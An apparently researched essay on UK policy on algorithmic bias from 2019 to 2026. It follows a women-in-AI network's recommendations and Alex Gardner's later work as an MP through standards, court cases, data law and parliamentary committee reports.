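The clause is useful because a project with money and staff tends to continue unless someone has to decide whether it should. But it needs a rule for making that decision. Even a gap between 93% and 60% may not justify stopping. If doctors working without the program detect only 50 of every 100 heart attacks in Black women, refusing to deploy it would leave some of those women undiagnosed. The developer should compare the program with existing care as well as comparing results between groups, and should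 ask whether doctors would trust it so much that they missed cases they now catch.

The standard took seven years to develop, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*. IEEE (2025) approved it on 11 December 2024 as IEEE 7003-2024 and published it on 24 January 2025. It remains active and is free to download. It covers how to choose data for checking bias, how to set and communicate the limits within which a system is safe to use, and how to stop users from misreading its results. The working group describes a "Bias Profile" as the standard's core, and IEEE distinguishes harmful bias from bias that designers introduce deliberately to improve a system. Neither description mentions a go/no-go clause.

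The standard is voluntary. Gardner accepted this but wanted regulation and certification to back it, so that an auditor could check a company's claim to have followed it. She was one of many contributors to the standard, so its publication is weak evidence of her personal influence.

### Black boxes, New York and Cardiff

Three of Gardner's supporting claims in the 2020 interview need correcting or qualifying. Her dismissal of the "black box" objection is hardest to defend for large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps one of its models took to reach its answers, but their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

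Her later work is more careful. The draft grant form in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* allows a system that nobody can explain, as long as the applicants fully justify it. In a keynote reported by Jisc, the British universities' technology body, she warned organisations to be wary of black boxes. Her example was a tool that recommended treatment for hip fractures. It was supposed to analyse X-rays, but the patient's age and the use of a portable scanner affected its recommendations much more than anything in the image. A hospital that knew this could have avoided paying for the tool. In the same talk, she used the phrase "human in the loophole" for staff who appear to decide but always follow the computer.

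Gardner's account of New York City was mostly right. A bill introduced there in 2017 would have made city agencies publish the source code of programs they used to make decisions about people. The version that passed, Local Law 49 of 2018, only set up a task force to make recommendations, and some of its members complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems it used. Gardner concluded that the task force had done "nothing of value all year". But it reported in November 2019, and that same month the mayor created a post to oversee the city's algorithms. Since Local Law 35 of 2022, agencies have also had to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, though this is much less than the original bill would have required.

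She was also pessimistic about the courts, saying that campaigners had challenged face recognition in Cardiff and London without success. This was correct for Cardiff in July 2020, because the High Court had rejected Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police the previous September. But the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on 11 August 2020, and Gardner and colleagues cited the victory in their 2021 article.

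The judges found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. They also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though they did not find that it was. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court did not accept that this excused the police.

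Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no damages. The case was not the kind of class action Gardner had hoped for, one that would hit organisations "in the pocket". For public bodies, however, the ruling established something close to what she wanted from new legislation. Under existing equality law, they must take reasonable steps to check a system for bias, even if its supplier objects. A private company owes that duty only when it carries out a public function.

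## What became of the demands in policy, 2019 to 2026

In early December 2026, Britain had new rules on automated decisions, some of which resemble what the network asked for in 2019. But it had no general law on AI, no AI regulator and no Certificate of Fairness.

| Demand in 2019 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A regulator to audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines | No AI regulator. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields |
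| Algorithmic impact assessments | No general duty. Organisations must assess high-risk uses of personal data, and public bodies must consider equality |
| A Certificate of Fairness with a quality mark | No official certificate. Companies can pay for audits against voluntary standards |
| Notice when a public body's machine makes a decision | A legal right to information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement |

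A later rule can match a recommendation without owing anything to it, because many other people were asking for the same things.

### The network after the launch

Gardner said in July 2020 that the network could reach the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee and the APPG on AI. She was describing access, which is easier to get than influence. The compulsory code that the committee had called for in 2019 mainly concerned harmful content on social media. The month of the network's launch is unknown, so it isn't clear whether the network launched before or after the committee called for the code.

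By 2022 the network was also campaigning abroad. It joined Equality Now, an international women's rights organisation, in holding a session on AI transparency at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. Bartoletti gave the talk, and the programme names her and Emma Gibson but not Gardner.

Much of the session developed ideas from 2019. Bartoletti's British quality mark had become a global "kitemark" for systems that had passed a fairness audit, and public bodies were to assess how their AI affected human rights. The session also covered the burden of proof in discrimination cases, which the ten recommendations had left out. Under British equality law, a claimant must produce facts from which a court could infer discrimination before the other side has to disprove it. If the burden moved earlier, the council in the housing benefit example would have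 to produce its figures for honest women and men, which the claimant can't see.

The session shows that the network was active in 2022, but its present status is less certain. A magazine's 2026 ranking still describes Bartoletti as the network's co-founder, but people keep that title after an organisation stops meeting.

### What people must be told

The law changed most on automated decisions. The GDPR had generally barred organisations from leaving a significant decision to a computer alone unless a contract, a specific law or the person's consent allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, allows this on most other legal grounds too, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But organisations must give the person information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human step in if the person asks.

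The Act permits more automated decisions, with safeguards. The housing benefit claimant would learn about the decision and could demand a review. The network also wanted councils to tell her that her score would have been 66 if she had changed address one fewer time, but the Act gives her no explicit right to that information.

The Act also partly closes a gap in the network's wording. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so the council should still have to meet its duties when an officer confirms 50 suspensions in a morning without reading the files, though it may be hard to prove that the files went unread. If the officer does weigh the score along with other evidence, these safeguards do not apply, whereas Gardner's info mark would still have shown the claimant that an algorithm was involved.

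In November 2021 the government published a separate measure that partly serves the same purpose, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies use this template to describe what a tool is for, what data it uses, how it affects decisions and how staff oversee it. Ministers made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but through policy rather than statute, and councils don't have to use it. The published records resemble the page that the info mark was meant to lead to, but there is no mark, so people have to find the records themselves.

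The government's own advisers probably influenced the standard more than the network did. In its 2020 report on bias, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended compulsory transparency for public-sector algorithms. Before the National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it was reviewing the Centre's recommendations and that the Cabinet Office was exploring ways to make such algorithms more transparent. It said this in an answer on gender disparities in AI, republished by Parallel Parliament. The network may have had some effect on the report, since Roger Taylor, who chaired the Centre, spoke at the network's launch. But the Centre had announced its work on bias by February 2019.

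### Assessments, certificates and training

The same answer describes the closest equivalent to the impact assessments the network demanded. Guidelines published in June 2020 recommended that diverse teams buy AI for the government and carry out an equality impact assessment alongside the data protection one. A department that followed them could have noticed what happened to the 440 honest women in the fraud example. But the guidelines were not binding, and they would not have applied to a company using the same program to vet tenants.

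Certification has moved towards checking how companies are run. At a hearing early in 2026, included in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), Gardner asked Ben Lyons of the security company Darktrace how it handled the combined risks of AI and cyber-security. Lyons replied that Darktrace was certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors applying it check whether a company has sound procedures for finding and handling risks. A company with such procedures can still sell a program that misses heart attacks in Black women, whereas the Certificate of Fairness was meant to cover the AI system itself.

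The government had already acted on training by the time it answered. Since 2019 it had worked on master's courses for people moving into AI and data science from other subjects, with scholarships for under-represented groups. Women made up 40% of the first 1,265 students and received 76% of the scholarships. These are good figures for a field in which women held about 17% of jobs, but they measure who started a course, not how many women stayed in the field.

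Ministers were still dealing with that problem in 2026. On 1 July, in an exchange republished by Westminster Brief, the science secretary Liz Kendall said the economy lost about £3.5 billion a year because women left the technology sector or changed jobs over avoidable barriers. She described a women in tech taskforce, a programme for girls of 12 and 13, and government placements for software developers returning to work after a break. Asked about quotas for women, she did not endorse them and said results would be more persuasive to companies.

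Johanna Baxter, a Labour MP, had prompted the exchange by telling Kendall that AI models for liver disease were twice as likely to miss it in women. Her example closely resembled Gardner's about heart attacks. By then, however, medical bias was a familiar subject in Parliament, which makes it harder to trace any one speech or policy back to the network. Sarah Russell, another Labour MP, had raised the shortage of good training data on gender and health the previous December.

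### Why there is no AI law

Governments of both main parties chose to rely on existing regulators. A Conservative white paper in March 2023 asked them to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, within their own fields. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. This was narrower than the network's demand and would probably not have covered a council's fraud score. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them.

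Ministers defended the approach as a way to get the benefits of AI without losing public confidence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee that Britain could capture the opportunity "only if people adopt it with trust", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. In October 2026 he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", Politics Home reported in *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

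Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued more specifically in a debate on 10 December 2025 that a law on AI as such would be like trying to "regulate a wheel rather than regulating the car" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said most of the harms that MPs had described were old ones that AI made quicker and easier, so Parliament should regulate how people use the tools and take care not to regulate a valuable technology "into insignificance". In the same debate Mark Sewards, a Labour MP who had built a chatbot version of himself, accepted the need for proportionate regulation but asked for businesses to have "the space to experiment". His chatbot had become safer but much less useful as he restricted it.

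Wrigley's argument weakens the network's case less than it might seem to, because most of the ten recommendations concerned uses, such as a decision about a benefit, a product on sale or a job that software replaces. It works better against licensing every AI system. But a council that buys a program often can't inspect the model inside it, let alone repair it, and a fault in one supplier's model may turn up in fifty councils. That is a reason to set standards for the models too, as Britain does for tyres as well as cars.

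Others defended voluntary codes. Chris Anley, a security specialist, told Gardner at the cyber-security hearings that the World Health Organization's handwashing guide was "entirely voluntary" and had saved millions of lives. People had their own reasons to follow that guide, since washing your hands also protects you. A software supplier does not protect itself in this way by testing for bias against benefit claimants, who are not its customers. The code would be more likely to work if councils refused to buy from suppliers who ignored it.

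In the debate, MPs on both sides of the chamber showed impatience with the government's position. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked for a timetable for an AI Bill and cited a survey in which 72% of the public said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reported that the science secretary had promised legislation where it was needed but "did not commit to an AI Bill".

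Shockat Adam, an independent MP, objected to the government turning its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. In his view, the change had shifted attention from algorithmic bias and discrimination to cyber-crime and national security. The change matters for the network's aims because the institute has more expertise in testing AI models than any other public body.

### Two committees ask for legislation

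In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, came close to the network's 2019 position. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that began in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee found that many regulators dealt with some harms from AI but none co-ordinated the work, so people could be harmed and have nowhere to go for redress. It saw the number of existing bodies as a reason to create another, whereas Daley had seen it in 2019 as a reason not to.

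In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a bill that would ban some uses of AI outright, require advance approval for others that carried a high risk to human rights, and leave low-risk systems with few obligations. An independent body would take complaints, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Organisations would have to say when and how they used AI that could significantly affect people. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards on automated decisions, and warned that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement.

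This is close to the medicines model, with the threshold that the 2019 version lacked, but the network and the committee differed on liability. The network offered lower liability to companies that held its certificate, while the committee complained that powerful developers already passed too much liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. For the housing benefit program, that would often be the supplier that trained it, though the council chose to provide old case files.

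The second report arose from a different worry, AI safety. In October 2026 former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs why they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of four large AI companies answered questions the same day, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, on 18 November, the committee published *Guardrails for growth*. It listed ten gaps in Britain's control of the most capable models, including no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports, no power to halt a release, and no adequate redress.

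The AI Security Institute tests new models with the companies' consent. If its findings differ from a company's own, it cannot make the company act. The committee wanted to change this by law, and argued that doing so would help growth because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It also thought Britain could earn money by exporting expertise in checking AI systems, much as Clement-Jones had argued at the network's launch.

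The network also called for independent checks and redress, but for different systems, such as the program a council uses to score claimants for fraud. Such a program is small and old-fashioned, and would not worry anyone at a hearing on frontier models. Parliament could close most of the ten gaps without helping the claimant. The part of the report most useful to her is its call for a framework of digital rights with remedies.

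The same difference appears in the four principles that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out to MPs on 30 November: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, whose committee had written *Guardrails for growth*, welcomed them as an echo of its report. Burnham used "transparency" to mean that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, whereas the network had meant that a public body should explain a decision to the person it affected. His principles created no legal duties, and he called them the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency.

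### Gardner as an MP

Gardner joined the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 21 October 2024, three and a half months after her election, according to UK Parliament. She also became a co-chair of the APPG on AI, which the network had once approached.

In a speech on 10 March 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament, Gardner discussed a £500 million government fund for British AI. She asked how ministers would ensure diversity among the people and organisations it supported, and also "in the problems we choose to tackle". She had made nearly the same argument about narrow teams in 2020. She also asked who would audit the results and whether oversight would continue after a funded project ended. As a backbencher in the governing party, she asked the minister for assurances, whereas in 2020 she had said that applicants who couldn't show they were fighting discrimination should get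 no money.

She also complained that people used "technology", "digital" and "AI" as if they meant the same thing. The distinction matters because a law on AI applies only to what it defines as AI. If the council's fraud score were a simple points formula, with ten points for a new bank account and ten for a change of address, a supplier might argue that the law didn't cover it, even though it would harm the same people.

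Her questions on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in the hearings early that year, are the closest to the network's demand for a regulator. The bill is about protecting computer networks, so her questions are only indirect evidence of what she wants for AI. Gardner said businesses might have to deal with as many as 14 regulators, sometimes with conflicting guidance, and asked whether a single cyber-security regulator would be better. Ian Hulme of the ICO answered that a single regulator would have to focus on the worst risks and might cover less than specialist regulators do. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, feared "a race to the bottom", with minimum standards loose enough to fit every industry. She accepted, however, that companies found it hard to deal with several regulators, and favoured a single place to report incidents.

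Gardner had worked for an NHS service that tried to give developers of medical AI one point of contact for several regulators, and told the committee that "three years on we were still ironing out all the glitches". For that reason she thought an opposition proposal to publish plans for a single reporting channel within 12 months was too hasty. Her experience supports having a single channel for complaints, but it also suggests that a new AI regulator would take a long time to work properly.

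She pressed several witnesses on whether the law should require companies to have a board member responsible for cyber risk, and spoke of "the old problem of where liability lies" when many companies in a long supply chain share responsibility. The same question arises when a heart attack is missed and the hospital, the software supplier and the maker of the underlying model can each blame the other two.

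Her committee lost much of its formal remit that autumn. In July the government had announced that it would abolish the science and technology department and divide its work among three others, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records. The committee, which had scrutinised that department, became the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). It can still choose to examine AI, a prominent theme among the more than 300 responses to its call for ideas, according to its *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026). But the main job of questioning the expanded business department passed to Byrne's committee, and Gardner was not a member of that committee when it published *Guardrails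 for growth*.
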